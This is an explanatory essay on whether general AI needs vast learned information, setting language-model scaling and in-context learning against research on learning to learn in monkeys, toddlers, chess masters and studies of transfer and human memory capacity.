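# Whether General AI Needs Vast Learned Information: Learning to Learn in People and Machines

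## The claim and the terms needed to test it

General AI means a computer system able to learn and do the full range of mental tasks that people can. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the AI company OpenAI, traces the term to a complaint about older programs. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he recalled that a chess program could beat the world champion Garry Kasparov but do nothing else, so people began to ask for an AI that could "just do all the things". "Strong AI" is often used to mean the same thing, but philosophers use it differently. John Searle, who introduced the phrase in 1980, used it for the thesis that a computer running the right program would literally have a mind. A system that could do everything a person can might still not have a mind, and the dispute over data and learning concerns only what systems can do.

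The leading candidates for general AI today are large language models, which learn from enormous collections of text. Many people doubt that they can get there. Machines, the doubters argue, become capable by absorbing huge amounts of information, while people become capable by learning how to learn, so more data and computing power will not produce general intelligence. The argument joins three claims, and each could be true or false without the others:

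1. The data claim: machines need very large amounts of learned information.
2. The strategy claim: people acquire learning strategies instead of stored content.
3. The ceiling claim: therefore scaling, which means adding parameters, training data and computing power, will not produce general AI.

Stored content consists of the particular facts, patterns and routines that a learner retains; in principle one could measure it in bits. A learning strategy is an acquired way of learning that makes new tasks quicker to learn.

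### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Software first cuts text into tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the network processes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have given the actual next token a higher probability, and repeats this across the whole collection of text. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), Patel estimates that the leading models have roughly five trillion parameters and are trained on somewhere between tens and hundreds of trillions of tokens, many thousands of times the language a person encounters by adulthood.

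Predicting the next token can teach a network more than word frequencies, though it isn't obvious why. *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, describes the stages of this learning. It measures error in bits per character, roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the next character. A network that knows nothing needs 8. Once it has learned that "e" is more common than "z" and that a space comes every few letters, it needs about 5. Learning spelling and punctuation lowers this to 3 or 4, and learning which words tend to occur together lowers it below 3. At around 2, its sentences start to make sense.

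After that, the gains become tiny and harder to learn. Reliably choosing "she" after a woman's name, where a cruder network would guess between "he" and "she", saves less than 0.02 bits per character on average. Remembering that someone in a story died ten sentences ago saves far less. People who play the same guessing game reach about 0.7 bits per character, and Gwern argues that the remaining gap between machines and people consists of causality, common sense and reasoning, so a network that closed it must have learned them. He admits that this always felt to him "too much like a magic trick", since a network might need more text than exists or use all its capacity on surface detail. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, persuaded him because it kept improving with size, in line with earlier trends.

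Reinforcement learning comes later and works by trial and reward instead of imitation. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a checking program scores them, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In one common method, the model makes hundreds or thousands of attempts per task. Patel regards this as a way of using computing power to produce data, since the model generates correct solutions and then learns to predict them much as it earlier learned to predict web pages. The process works only if the model sometimes succeeds at the start. Patel says this is why AI companies also pay hundreds of specialists per skill to write worked examples and marking schemes.

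### Reading a lot and keeping a little

The data claim conflates how much information a learner takes in with how much it keeps. Language models keep far less than they take in. In *AGI is still a decade away* (2025), an interview with the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Patel gave the example of Meta's Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. It was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which leaves room to store roughly 0.07 bits per token. Karpathy called what the model retains a "hazy recollection" of the training text.

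Karpathy also gave one of the clearest statements of the strategy claim. He said that people are bad at memorising, and that this helps them by forcing them to look for general patterns. A language model can repeat a random string after training on it once or twice, and he suspects that what it has memorised hinders it. He would like to remove most of this material and keep a "cognitive core" of problem-solving procedures. He guesses that a billion parameters might be enough for the core, compared with about a trillion in the leading models of the time.

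Nobody has built such a core, so this is a forecast. Even if it is right, it supports the doubters less than they might hope. Karpathy would leave some basic knowledge in, because it is hard to think when you have to look everything up. He also expects that the small model would probably learn from a much bigger one, so making the core would still require a model trained on a vast amount of text, even though the core itself would hold little knowledge.

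### Sample efficiency and priors

Sample efficiency is how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Some researchers, including François Chollet, base their definition of intelligence on it. Sample efficiency differs from skill, since a system can play superb chess after millions of games and still be a very inefficient learner. Patel gives the example of driving, which takes a teenager about 20 hours of practice to learn. He estimates that, even counting the previous sixteen years of looking and moving about, the teenager needs at least a thousand times less data than Waymo's and Tesla's self-driving systems have needed.

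Those sixteen years matter because they give the new driver useful priors. A prior is whatever a learner assumes before seeing any data from the task at hand, and a good one reduces the practice needed. The new driver already expects solid objects to stay solid and can tell a car from a hedge. Sutskever thinks he could recognise cars well enough to drive when he was five.

People disagree about how much of the human prior comes from evolution, and the answer affects how fairly we can compare a person's few words with a model's trillions. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told Patel in *We are near the end of the exponential* (2026) that a language model begins as random numbers, while a brain begins with its regions already wired to its senses. He therefore places pretraining somewhere between human evolution and human learning. Patel replies that the human genome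 is about three gigabytes, of which 1 or 2 percent codes for proteins, while the parameters of a leading model fill terabytes. He argues that this is too little space to specify a finished brain. He thinks evolution more likely provided good settings and goals for learning, and that the learning still happens within a lifetime.

That seems right, but the size of a prior in bytes is a poor guide to how much practice it saves, because a few well-chosen assumptions can rule out many wrong hypotheses. Sutskever has a better test, which is how old the skill is. Our ancestors had hundreds of millions of years to get good at seeing and moving, so inherited priors could explain a lot of our ability there. Mathematics and programming are far too recent for that. He infers that if people still learn them from little data, they probably have a better way of learning in general.

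### Two loops

Learning to learn, which machine-learning researchers call meta-learning, means learning new tasks faster through experience with earlier ones. It can be pictured as two loops. The slow outer loop runs across many tasks and shapes the learner. In the fast inner loop, that learner learns one new task.

Studying foreign languages is a familiar example of learning to learn. Someone starting a fourth language usually knows how to listen for word endings and handle sounds their first language lacks, and knows that verbs may change to match their subjects. *Enhanced activations in the dorsal inferior frontal gyrus* (2024) calls the general idea that knowledge of any earlier language can make the next one easier the cumulative-enhancement model.

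The measured effect is smaller than people commonly believe. In *Enhanced activations in syntax-related regions for multilinguals while acquiring a new language* (2021), Umejima, Flynn and Sakai taught some basic Kazakh to 49 native speakers of Japanese. Kazakh was a third language for 21 of them, who already knew English, and a fourth for the other 28, who knew English and another foreign language, mostly Spanish. At three levels of increasing difficulty, participants listened to Kazakh sentences and judged whether the grammar was right and whether nouns and verbs matched. They passed a task by getting at least six of eight trials right in each of two blocks.

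The two groups needed about the same number of blocks to pass, but the multilinguals sped up more during their first exposure to Kazakh. Among the multilinguals, those with stronger second and third languages finished the preparatory stage in fewer blocks, though the correlation was modest (−0.38). Talent could account for part of that, since people who are good at learning languages tend to do well in all of them. Both groups needed fewer blocks for the later grammar than for the opening stages, even though the later grammar was more complex.

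The example also shows how hard it is to separate strategy from content. Verbs agree with their subjects in Kazakh, English and Spanish, but not in Japanese. A participant who learned quickly may have had a better method of learning languages or may already have known about agreement, and in practice the method may largely consist of knowing things like that.

In a language model, pretraining can serve as the outer loop and in-context learning as the inner loop. During in-context learning, the model picks up a task from examples or instructions in its prompt without changing its parameters. Gwern explains how pretraining could produce this ability. A network can memorise a few tasks, but it lacks the capacity to memorise a huge number of slightly different ones, so a general procedure for working out the current task becomes the more compact way to predict well. Training on many tasks also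 gives the network informative priors, so it needs fewer examples to learn the next one.

If that account is right, the data claim and the strategy claim can both be true, because a learner may need vast information in the outer loop before it can learn from little in the inner loop. This may also apply to people, with evolution and a long childhood as their outer loop. Anyone who argues that people don't need much data because they learn how to learn therefore has to specify which loop they mean.

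### Two camps

Gwern's strong scaling hypothesis is the boldest optimistic position. It holds that once researchers have a network design that works at any size, they can simply train ever larger versions on more varied data, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all of it. In the weak version, which he attributed to the AI company DeepMind, researchers must still invent the right algorithms piece by piece before scaling each one. Believers in scaling also cite *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton found that in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers built in human knowledge and did well for a while, but then lost to general methods that used more computing power, above all search and learning.

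The critics think that models still lack the sample efficiency general AI needs. Sutskever says that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and he doubts that a hundred times more scale would transform everything. Patel has moved toward this view. In *Will scaling work?* (2023), he gave a 70 percent chance that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, would reach general AI by 2040. By 2026 he was arguing that progress had come mainly from more and better data, and that it was unclear whether training had become much more sample-efficient. He concedes that this may matter less than it sounds, because a company can train a model very inefficiently and spread the cost over billions of uses. The ceiling claim therefore follows from the data claim only if there are important tasks for which nobody can supply the data in advance.

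Amodei agrees with the critics that the gap exists and calls it a genuine puzzle, but he guesses that it probably doesn't matter because training on varied data helps models generalise. OpenAI's first GPT model was trained on fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text. Its successor was trained on a wide range of web text and began to cope with things it had never seen. Given a list of house sizes and prices, for example, it could continue the pattern, though not very well. He expects reinforcement learning to generalise in the same way as its tasks become more varied. Patel asked him why companies still build practice environments for particular office programs if models are becoming able to learn on the fly. Amodei answered that the aim is breadth and that no one is trying to cover every skill. The two camps disagree about whether training on many tasks produces a learner that can manage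 the next one without training on it, and experiments can provide evidence on this question.

Sutton now criticises language models. This is largely consistent with his essay, which was about computing power and never recommended copying human text. He ended it by calling for machines that can make discoveries as people do, rather than machines that contain what people have already discovered. In a 2025 interview with Patel he said that language models mimic people, have no real goal and do not learn from what happens to them. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* (2026) he called them both a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson, because they use enormous computing power but depend on a finite stock of human writing. His main complaint there was that their parameters never change while people use them. He wants continual learning, in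 which a system keeps learning from experience after training, and retains what it learns, without losing earlier skills.

Khurram Javed, his former student and current business partner, said in the same interview that one probably could not add this to an existing model. The algorithms they have in mind would have to train a new model from the start, because the algorithms learn how to learn while taking in knowledge.

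## Harlow's monkeys and toddlers' nouns: learning how to learn

Psychologists were measuring learning to learn decades before anyone tried to build it into software. In 1942 the anthropologist Gregory Bateson remarked that people and animals in laboratories improve from one experiment to the next, as well as within each one. He had no data, but he sketched the graphs he expected, as Thomas (2019) recounts in *Learning to learn*. His sketches closely resemble the graphs that Harry Harlow, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin, published seven years later in *The Formation of Learning Sets*.

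Harlow hid food under one of two different objects, then let a monkey move one object and take whatever was under it. The food stayed under the same object on every trial of a problem, but that object switched between left and right, so the monkey had to choose by object, not by side. After a set number of trials, Harlow started a new problem with two new objects. Eight monkeys each worked through 344 problems, with 50 trials on each of the first 32, six on each of the next 200 and about nine on each of the last 112, or roughly 3,800 choices per monkey.

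On the first trial of a problem a monkey can only guess, because it has never seen the objects. On the second, the only useful information it has is whether there was food under the object it picked. The monkeys barely used this information at first. Medin (1972), in *Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys*, reports that they chose correctly on 52 percent of second trials in the first eight problems, when guessing would give 50 percent, and on over 90 percent in the last 112 problems.

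A rule about outcomes can explain this, because it works on every problem: keep the object if it had food, and switch if it didn't. Harlow's student Marvin Levine later called this "win-stay, lose-shift". Following it takes only enough memory to carry one outcome over to the next trial. Memory of earlier objects can't explain the monkeys' performance, because the objects were new each time and a feature that marked the right object in one problem could mark the wrong one in the next. The monkeys weren't just getting used to the apparatus either, since experimenters usually let them practise moving objects for food before the series began.

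### What the monkeys remembered

Harlow believed that the strategy had replaced the memories. He wrote that a monkey at the end of the series did not have 344 separate habits, and he doubted that it would do much better than chance if it were given an old problem again.

This is the strategy claim applied to monkeys, and it was false for them. A few years later Harlow and two colleagues unintentionally repeated a set of 90 problems after a month. Young monkeys scored above chance on the first trials, although they had seen each pair only six times. In another experiment that Medin reviews, four monkeys practised extensively on 72 pairs of objects and still chose correctly about 90 percent of the time after gaps of one to seven months.

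Blue jays come closer to what Harlow described. Trained jays kept the general rule for five months but forgot within minutes which particular objects had been right. So a learner can have a strategy without keeping much content, although the monkeys, which are more closely related to us, kept both.

It is also unclear how abstract the monkeys' strategy was. Win-stay, lose-shift also solves reversal problems, in which the food moves to the other object partway through. A monkey that had fully grasped the rule should handle reversals at once, but experience with ordinary problems helps monkeys with reversals only partly. Chimpanzees do better at transferring from reversals to ordinary problems. After practice at reversing a single problem, they were efficient on new objects from the second trial.

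Medin suggested a less abstract explanation, that monkeys "learn what to expect" more than they learn how to learn. In a new problem, a monkey could respond to either of the two objects or to the left or right position. Hundreds of rewarded choices teach it to expect food from objects, and because new objects resemble old ones, the expectation carries over to both objects in a new pair. The monkey still doesn't know which object is right, but it pays more attention to the objects than to the positions, so a single outcome is enough to sway its choice. Medin's computer simulation produced learning curves and errors much like those of real monkeys.

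Whichever account is right, the monkeys were using rewards as information, not simply repeating whatever had just earned them food. When experimenters taught monkeys the opposite rule, to abandon an object that had just had food under it, the monkeys learned it more easily than win-stay. A marble could also signal the right object just as well as food did.

What the monkeys acquired came from experience and made new problems quicker to learn, so it counts as a learning strategy even if Medin is right. But on his account the strategy looks a lot like content, as with the students of Kazakh, who may just have known that verbs can agree with their subjects.

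### Practice has to vary

Large amounts of practice did little for the monkeys if the problems stayed the same. Medin describes how the psychologist Arthur Riopelle gave monkeys 2,000 trials on only six problems. They then learned new problems about as well as monkeys with no training. In a later experiment, Riopelle used four objects, but he presented them in every pairing and made each member of a pair correct in some problems and wrong in others. After 216 of these problems, the monkeys' performance on new objects was excellent from the start.

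The likely reason is that a monkey can memorise the answers to six fixed problems, but when the answers keep contradicting each other, it has to pay attention to what happened on the last trial. Gwern explains in-context learning in language models by the same pressure.

Four objects were enough in Riopelle's experiment, but more variety helps. Riopelle and a colleague later gave one group of monkeys ten new problems a day and gave other monkeys three new problems and seven repeats. The monkeys that saw only new problems did better afterwards on unfamiliar objects.

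How quickly an animal learns to learn also depends on the abilities it starts with. Psychologists once used Harlow's task to rank species. After 400 problems, a rhesus monkey was right on 85 percent of second trials, while a rat reached only 60 percent after 1,800. The psychologist who proposed the ranking eventually gave it up, because primates see so much better than most other mammals that nobody could tell poor learning from poor eyesight.

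Rats do well when the problems involve smells. Thomas and a colleague had three rats choose among three scented ping-pong balls, two of which smelled the same. On problems 16 to 30, the rats chose correctly on 87 percent of second trials. But they never learned that the odd one out was always correct, which would have let them succeed on the first trial as well.

The ability to learn how to learn also varies with age. *Performance of infant rhesus monkeys on discrimination learning, delayed response* (Harlow, Harlow and colleagues, 1960) compared groups of monkeys aged 60 to 360 days. The ability to learn a first pair of objects levelled off at about 150 days. Learning to learn took longer to develop. The youngest monkeys showed almost none of it, and even the oldest group fell short of adults. These comparisons can't separate the effects of brain growth from those of having lived longer.

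### Teaching toddlers to notice shape

Children face a harder version of Harlow's problem when they learn words. An adult who points at a cup and says "cup" could mean the whole object, its handle, its colour or what it is made of. By the age of three, children usually extend a new name to other things of the same shape. This works well because most of the object names that young English speakers learn first apply to things that are similar in shape. In *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention* (2002), Smith, Jones and colleagues tested whether children pick up this habit from the words they already know, and whether it then helps them learn more words.

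They recruited 16 children aged 17 months, who were too young to rely on shape consistently, and trained eight of them. Once a week for seven weeks, each of the eight played with four pairs of unfamiliar objects for five minutes per pair, which came to less than two and a half hours in total. The objects in a pair had the same shape but differed in size, colour and texture. The experimenter called each object by a made-up name, such as "dax" or "zup", at least ten times, then briefly showed the child something with a different shape and said it wasn't a dax.

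In the eighth week, the experimenter held up one of the training objects, named it and asked the child to find another among three new objects, one matching it in shape, one in colour and one in texture. The trained children picked the matching shape 88 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for the untrained children, which is about what they would get by guessing.

The test in the ninth week used new objects with new names, because the trained children might only have learned what daxes and zups look like. They still chose by shape 70 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the untrained children.

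Between the first and eighth weeks, the trained children also learned an average of 41 real words for objects, while the untrained children learned 14, according to checklists their parents filled in. The two groups did not differ in how many other words they learned.

That is a remarkable result for two hours of play, but with only eight children in a group, a few early talkers could have shifted the average a lot. The parents had also watched the training and could have continued it at home. To deal with the second problem, Smith and colleagues repeated the experiment with 24 new children in three groups of eight. One group had the original training, shortened by a week. Another heard names for pairs that matched in colour or texture instead of shape. The third played with the same-shape pairs but never heard names for them.

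Only the children with the original training extended new names by shape, which they did 65 percent of the time. By the fifth week they knew more object names than the colour-and-texture group, and by the seventh they had also passed the children who heard no names. Parents in the colour-and-texture group had watched an experimenter name objects in the same way, so enthusiasm at home probably doesn't explain the result. But the experiment was small, and the same researchers ran the repeat.

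Shape is also a less dominant cue than psychologists once thought. Later work found that preschoolers may go by an object's function instead, especially when the function explains why the object is built the way it is.

Smith and colleagues expected that similar training could teach children to attend to other properties, but that it would speed up learning outside the laboratory only if the lesson matched the words children hear. A child who had learned to go by colour would be worse prepared to learn words like "cup" and "ball". The habit of going by shape is useful because ordinary nouns have the same structure as the training objects.

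### Bags of marbles

In *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007) use an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman to explain how a toddler could get such a general assumption from just four made-up words.

Suppose you empty several bags from a stack of bags of marbles and find that some hold only black marbles and others only white ones. You then draw one black marble from a new bag. You would probably bet that the rest of the bag is black too, although one marble is weak evidence on its own, because you learned from the earlier bags that each bag in the stack has a single colour. Goodman called this kind of belief an overhypothesis, because it limits which hypotheses about the new bag are worth considering.

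A simplified version of their model puts numbers on this. Suppose the learner's expectations about a bag's share of black marbles follow what statisticians call a Beta(*a*, *a*) distribution. In effect, the learner acts as if *a* black marbles and *a* white marbles had already come out of the bag. After one real black marble, the tally is *a* + 1 black marbles out of 2*a* + 1, so:

probability that the next marble is black = (*a* + 1) / (2*a* + 1)

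Someone used to single-colour bags will have a low value of *a*, while someone used to mixed bags will have a high one. If *a* is 0.1, the imaginary marbles have little effect, and one black marble raises the probability of another from 0.5 to 0.92. If *a* is 10, the imaginary marbles far outweigh the real one, and the probability rises only to 0.52.

The learner can work out *a* from the earlier bags. The same formula gives the probability that two marbles from one bag will match, which is 0.92 when *a* is 0.1 and 0.52 when *a* is 10. If these are the only two possibilities, each matching pair multiplies the odds on the lower value by 1.75, and ten matching pairs from ten bags multiply them by about 270. A pair with one black and one white marble multiplies the odds on the higher value by 5.7. So two marbles from each of ten bags can be enough for the learner to form a belief about every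 bag in the stack, including unopened ones.

The full model also estimates how common each colour is across the stack, and it can treat several features separately. This lets it reproduce an experimental result on how people generalise. Participants imagined visiting a Pacific island and meeting one brown-skinned, obese member of a tribe called the Barratos. They concluded that most Barratos were brown but estimated that far fewer were obese, often explaining that members of a tribe tend to share a skin colour but vary in weight.

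Kemp and colleagues gave their model data on 20 tribes that followed this pattern, with 20 members from each. The model then learned almost as much about a new tribe's skin colour from one member as it would have from 20. A version that could not adjust its overhypotheses learned nothing about a new tribe from the previous 20 tribes.

In the toddlers' case, each name is like a bag, and each object with that name is like a marble in it. Hearing "dax" for two things with the same shape and different colours lowers *a* for shape and raises it for colour. This may also explain why the children who heard no names didn't acquire the habit. They saw matching shapes but had no evidence about what things with the same name have in common.

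The account still needs priors. A learner must start with some expectation about *a*, and Kemp and colleagues supplied one. They accept that some overhypotheses must be innate, and propose adding levels to the model until the assumptions at the top are simple or general enough to be plausibly innate. They present the model as describing what a rational learner would conclude from the data, and leave open how a brain would do it.

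### A network that learns with its parameters frozen

Wang and Kurth-Nelson (2018), with colleagues at DeepMind, proposed how a brain might learn to learn. In the standard theory of learning from reward, the chemical messenger dopamine signals how much better or worse an outcome was than expected, and this signal adjusts the connections between neurons so that successful choices become more likely. But the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead, also keeps track of recent choices and rewards, and it seems to run a learning process of its own through its changing activity. They suggested that the dopamine system trains the prefrontal one. Over many related tasks, dopamine would slowly change the prefrontal network's connections (the outer loop) until the network could learn a new task quickly through its activity (the inner loop).

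They tested the idea on a recurrent neural network, in which activity at one moment feeds into the next, so the network can carry information forward without changing any parameters. At each step it received its current observation, its last action and its last reward. They trained it by reinforcement learning on a series of choices between left and right. Each side gave a reward with a certain probability, and the probabilities changed from one problem to the next.

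Then they froze the parameters and gave the network new problems. It still tried both sides and gradually settled on the better one, about as efficiently as standard algorithms for this kind of choice. Since the parameters could no longer change, all this learning must have happened in the network's activity.

The inner loop also learned much faster than the outer one. In another test, the payout probabilities held steady for a while and then began to fluctuate. The frozen network put more weight on recent outcomes during the unstable periods, as people do. Its learning rates were orders of magnitude higher than the 0.00005 that the researchers had used to adjust its parameters during training.

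DeepMind also recreated Harlow's experiment for a neural network, using pairs of pictures on a simulated screen instead of objects. After training on many pairs, the network could pick the right picture from the second trial onward, even when both pictures were new and its parameters were frozen.

This shows that simple reward learning can produce a learning set, which Harlow could not show, but it doesn't show that monkeys form theirs in the same way. The researchers left out many anatomical details and aimed only for behaviour of the right general kind. NeuWrite West's *How the brain learns to learn*, a neuroscience blog article, describes a direct test of the theory, which is to disrupt the supply of dopamine to the prefrontal cortex and see whether animals stop improving from one Harlow problem to the next.

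In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, a post announcing their work, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) contrasted people, who grasp a new video game within minutes, with AI systems that need the equivalent of thousands of hours. Their network narrows that gap only in a limited sense. It learned new problems quickly because it had already trained at length on problems of the same kind, much as Harlow's monkeys needed hundreds of pairs of objects before they could learn from one trial.

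Its strategy also depended on which problems it had trained on. In one version, the two payout probabilities always added up to 1, so a good left side meant a bad right side. A network trained on these problems found the better side faster than one trained on problems where the two probabilities were unrelated. The same shortcut could mislead it on problems where both sides might be good. The toddlers' habit was narrow too, since it helped them learn object names but no other words. Pretraining on text covers a far wider range of problems, so the strategies a language model learns may transfer further.

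## Chess masters: how much knowledge people store

Harlow's monkeys kept both the strategy and the details, though he had expected them to lose the details. The strategy claim holds only if people differ from the monkeys in this. Chess should be a favourable case for the claim, because the rules fit on a page, a player needs no facts about the outside world, and it is natural to assume that masters win by calculating further ahead.

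The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that chess masters considered about as many possible moves as weaker players did, perhaps even fewer, but the moves they considered were better. Their memory set them apart. After looking at a position from a real game for five seconds, masters could rebuild it almost perfectly on an empty board, while weaker players did much worse.

In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) repeated his experiment with a master, a strong club player and a beginner. They used positions from about the 21st move of real games, with 24 to 26 pieces still on the board. On the first attempt the master put about 16 pieces on the right squares, the club player eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, playing strength made no difference, and all three players did worse than the beginner had on the real positions.

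So the master did not have an unusually good memory in general. He wasn't relying on memories of whole games either. In another nine positions, he recognised four, always within a second, but he placed pieces almost as accurately on the five he didn't recognise (79 percent correct) as on the four he did (83 percent).

Chase and Simon argued that the master saw familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks, typically something like a king behind a row of its own pawns. The timing of the players' movements supports this. When the players rebuilt a position from memory, they put down a few pieces in quick succession and then paused. Pieces placed less than two seconds apart often defended each other, stood side by side or were of the same kind. Pieces separated by a longer pause had such connections not much more often than expected by chance. A master can hold only a few items in mind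 at once, like anyone else, but each item is a group of several pieces.

### Counting the patterns

Simon and another colleague, Kevin Gilmartin, wrote a program that learned chunks and tested it on the same memory task. By extrapolating from its scores, they estimated that a master knows between 10,000 and 100,000 chunks. Most later accounts put the figure at 50,000, roughly the number of words a college-educated person knows.

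The evidence for such a large number was thin. In *Expert Chess Memory*, Gobet and Simon (1998) conceded that the 1973 study was little more than exploratory. Its only master had not been playing much and recalled less than other masters did. The players also moved real pieces by hand, so a chunk could have looked small only because a hand can hold just a few pieces at once. When Gobet and Simon had people rebuild positions on a computer screen, the masters' chunks were substantially larger.

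The psychologist Dennis Holding thought as few as 2,500 chunks might be enough. He suggested that a chunk records only how its pieces relate to each other, so one chunk could cover the same pattern in either colour and anywhere on the board. Gobet and Simon (1996) tested this in *Recall of Random and Distorted Chess Positions* by showing 25 players mirror images of real positions. Reversing a board from left to right preserves every attack and defence but moves the patterns to squares where they seldom occur. Masters placed 77 percent of the pieces correctly when left and right were unchanged and 63 percent when they were reversed. Weaker players also did worse on the reversed boards, as did a program that stored every chunk with its exact squares. Remembering the squares makes sense because a pattern's value depends on its location. A knight on c3 controls eight squares, but if the whole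 pattern moves two files to the left, the knight controls only four.

That result undermines Holding's reason for a low number, but it doesn't show how many chunks masters store. Later simulations raised the estimate. *Five Seconds or Sixty?*, by Gobet and Simon, describes a program that needed about 500 chunks to match the recall of club players, 10,000 to match players just below master level and 300,000 to come close to masters, who still recalled slightly more. Gobet and Simon had no independent way to check that a master's memory is this large, and a program that stored patterns more efficiently might need fewer chunks.

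Even 300,000 chunks would take up little room on a computer. There are 12 kinds of chess piece, counting both colours, and 64 squares, so specifying one piece and its square takes about 9.6 bits. A chunk of five pieces then needs 48 bits, and 300,000 chunks need about 14 million bits, or 1.8 megabytes. This estimate leaves out the moves and plans that each chunk brings to mind, which could easily need more room than the chunks.

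### Knowledge that speeds up learning

Masters also learn new positions faster than club players. Gobet and Simon showed players positions for between one second and a minute, and estimated how quickly they learned the pieces they had missed in the first second. On positions from real games, the masters' rate was more than ten times that of the club players, although this is a rough estimate from only five masters. On scrambled boards, where the masters' knowledge no longer applied, their rate was only about three times as high.

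Gobet and Simon explain the masters' speed by "templates", which are large chunks with empty slots. A master who recognises the layout from a common opening knows where about a dozen pieces stand and can quickly note how this game differs. In their model, filling a slot takes a quarter of a second, but they think building a template may take hours. A template is stored content, a particular pattern from a particular opening, but it is also a learning strategy because it makes new positions quicker to learn.

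Later work has confirmed the masters' smaller advantage on scrambled boards, which did not show up in 1973. *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) combined results from 28 groups of participants in chess, music, programming and other fields. The correlation between expertise and memory for scrambled material was 0.41, or 0.29 after correcting for weak results that tend to go unpublished. Any scramble contains a few familiar patterns by chance, and someone who knows more patterns will spot more of them.

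Chess skill may involve more than patterns. Holding and a colleague asked players to find the best move in random positions. The stronger players searched more effectively, even though they remembered the positions no better than the weaker ones. They seemed to be using a strategy that works without familiar content. Gobet and Simon reply that familiar patterns can appear as a player imagines the next few moves, and a memory test on the original position would miss them. But even if Holding was right about search, masters would have a strategy in addition to their thousands of patterns, and the strategy claim holds only if they have a strategy instead of those patterns.

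### Practice seldom spreads far

If people mainly acquired general strategies, practice at one mental task should improve performance at others. Psychologists have been looking for this effect, called transfer, for more than a century. *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (Thorndike and Woodworth, 1901) describes an experiment in which six people estimated the areas of paper shapes. They then practised on rectangles, checking the true area after every guess, and by the end their average errors ranged from 0.4 to 4 square centimetres. When they went back to triangles, circles and irregular shapes of similar size, their average errors ranged from 5 to 21 square centimetres, and two of the six did worse than before the training.

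One participant's error on the other shapes fell from 28 to about 5. This person had noticed that they tended to guess too low and learned to correct for it, which helps with any shape. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice on one task probably improves another only where the two share "identical elements", such as this habit of correction.

They also pointed out a limit of their experiments, which measured how well people did on the second task but not how fast they improved at it. Practice might help someone learn a new task faster even if it doesn't make them better at it at first. Harlow measured this speed of learning in his monkeys, but most research on transfer in people has left it out.

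Modern studies distinguish near transfer, in which training helps with similar tasks, from far transfer, in which it helps with tasks that have little in common with the training. *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) pooled earlier meta-analyses covering almost 22,000 participants and compared the gains from training with those of control groups. Some participants had trained their working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a few seconds, and others had learned chess or music or played video games. A good control group is active, which means its members also do something demanding, because people may improve just from expecting to.

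Memory training improved performance on other memory tasks. The average gain over active control groups was 0.24 standard deviations, or 0.19 after a correction for unpublished results, which would be about three points on an IQ scale. Children gained more than adults. But when compared with active controls and corrected in the same way, the estimate for far transfer was zero for every kind of training and every age group. *Cognitive Training*, a later review, reaches the same conclusion. The result for music is still disputed, because critics who reanalysed the data and divided near from far transfer differently found a small benefit of about 0.23 standard deviations.

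So learning chess probably won't make a child better at mathematics. This is some evidence against the idea that people get their flexibility from a few all-purpose learning strategies, because demanding practice ought to be a good way to acquire them. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Sala and colleagues measured performance immediately after the training. A programme that only helped people learn their next subject faster would have seemed not to work.

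School is the main counterexample. *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 42 datasets covering more than 600,000 people. Clever children tend to stay in school longer, so it included only studies that could separate the effect of schooling from this tendency. The gain per extra year of education was about one IQ point in studies that took account of an earlier intelligence test, about two in studies of laws that forced pupils to stay longer, and about five in comparisons of children born just before and just after the cutoff date for starting school. The benefits seemed to last into old age.

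Part of this must be near transfer, because many intelligence tests include vocabulary and arithmetic, which schools teach. Ritchie, Bates and Deary studied this in 2015 using about a thousand Scots who took intelligence tests at 11 and again around 70. The pattern of scores was better explained by education improving particular skills than by it raising general intelligence.

A school year also includes many hundreds of hours of practice across a range of subjects, while a memory course repeats a few exercises for some hours. Riopelle's monkeys gained far more from varied problems than from long practice on a few fixed ones. If people are similar, broad learning may produce broad ability, but mostly by giving them many skills and facts, each of which helps with tasks that have something in common with it.

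### A lifetime in megabytes

People clearly store a lot, but it is hard to say how much in bits. The best-known attempt is *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), by the psychologist Thomas Landauer. He used experiments in which people read text or looked at pictures and then took memory tests. From their scores, he calculated that they must have kept around one or two bits per second. Two bits per second for 16 hours a day over 70 years would be about 3 billion bits. Landauer allowed for forgetting and checked the result against estimates of how much knowledge people need for what they do from memory. His figures clustered around a billion bits, or 125 megabytes.

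Lionel Standing's *Learning 10,000 pictures* (1973) shows that people can remember thousands of pictures after seeing each one once, though this might require few bits. His participants saw 10,000 photographs over several days, for five seconds each. He then showed them pairs of pictures, one old and one new, and they picked the old one 83 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent. Someone who remembered 66 percent of the pictures, or about 6,600, and guessed on the rest would be expected to score 83 percent. But people can pass this test by remembering just enough about each picture to tell it from a new one, which takes much less information than the picture contains.

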